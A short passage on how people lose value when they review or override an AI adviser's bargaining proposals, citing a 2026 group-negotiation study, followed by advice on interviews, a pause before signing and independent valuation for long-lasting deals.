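People can also lose gains from trade when they review an AI system's proposal. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with an AI system as adviser, coach or delegate. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own did, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. The evidence for gains from full delegation was only suggestive.

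For a deal that lasts decades, a long interview at the start and a mandatory pause before signing seem worthwhile. During that pause, the owner should read the contract itself and have someone else calculate what the handover date is worth at the owner's discount rate.
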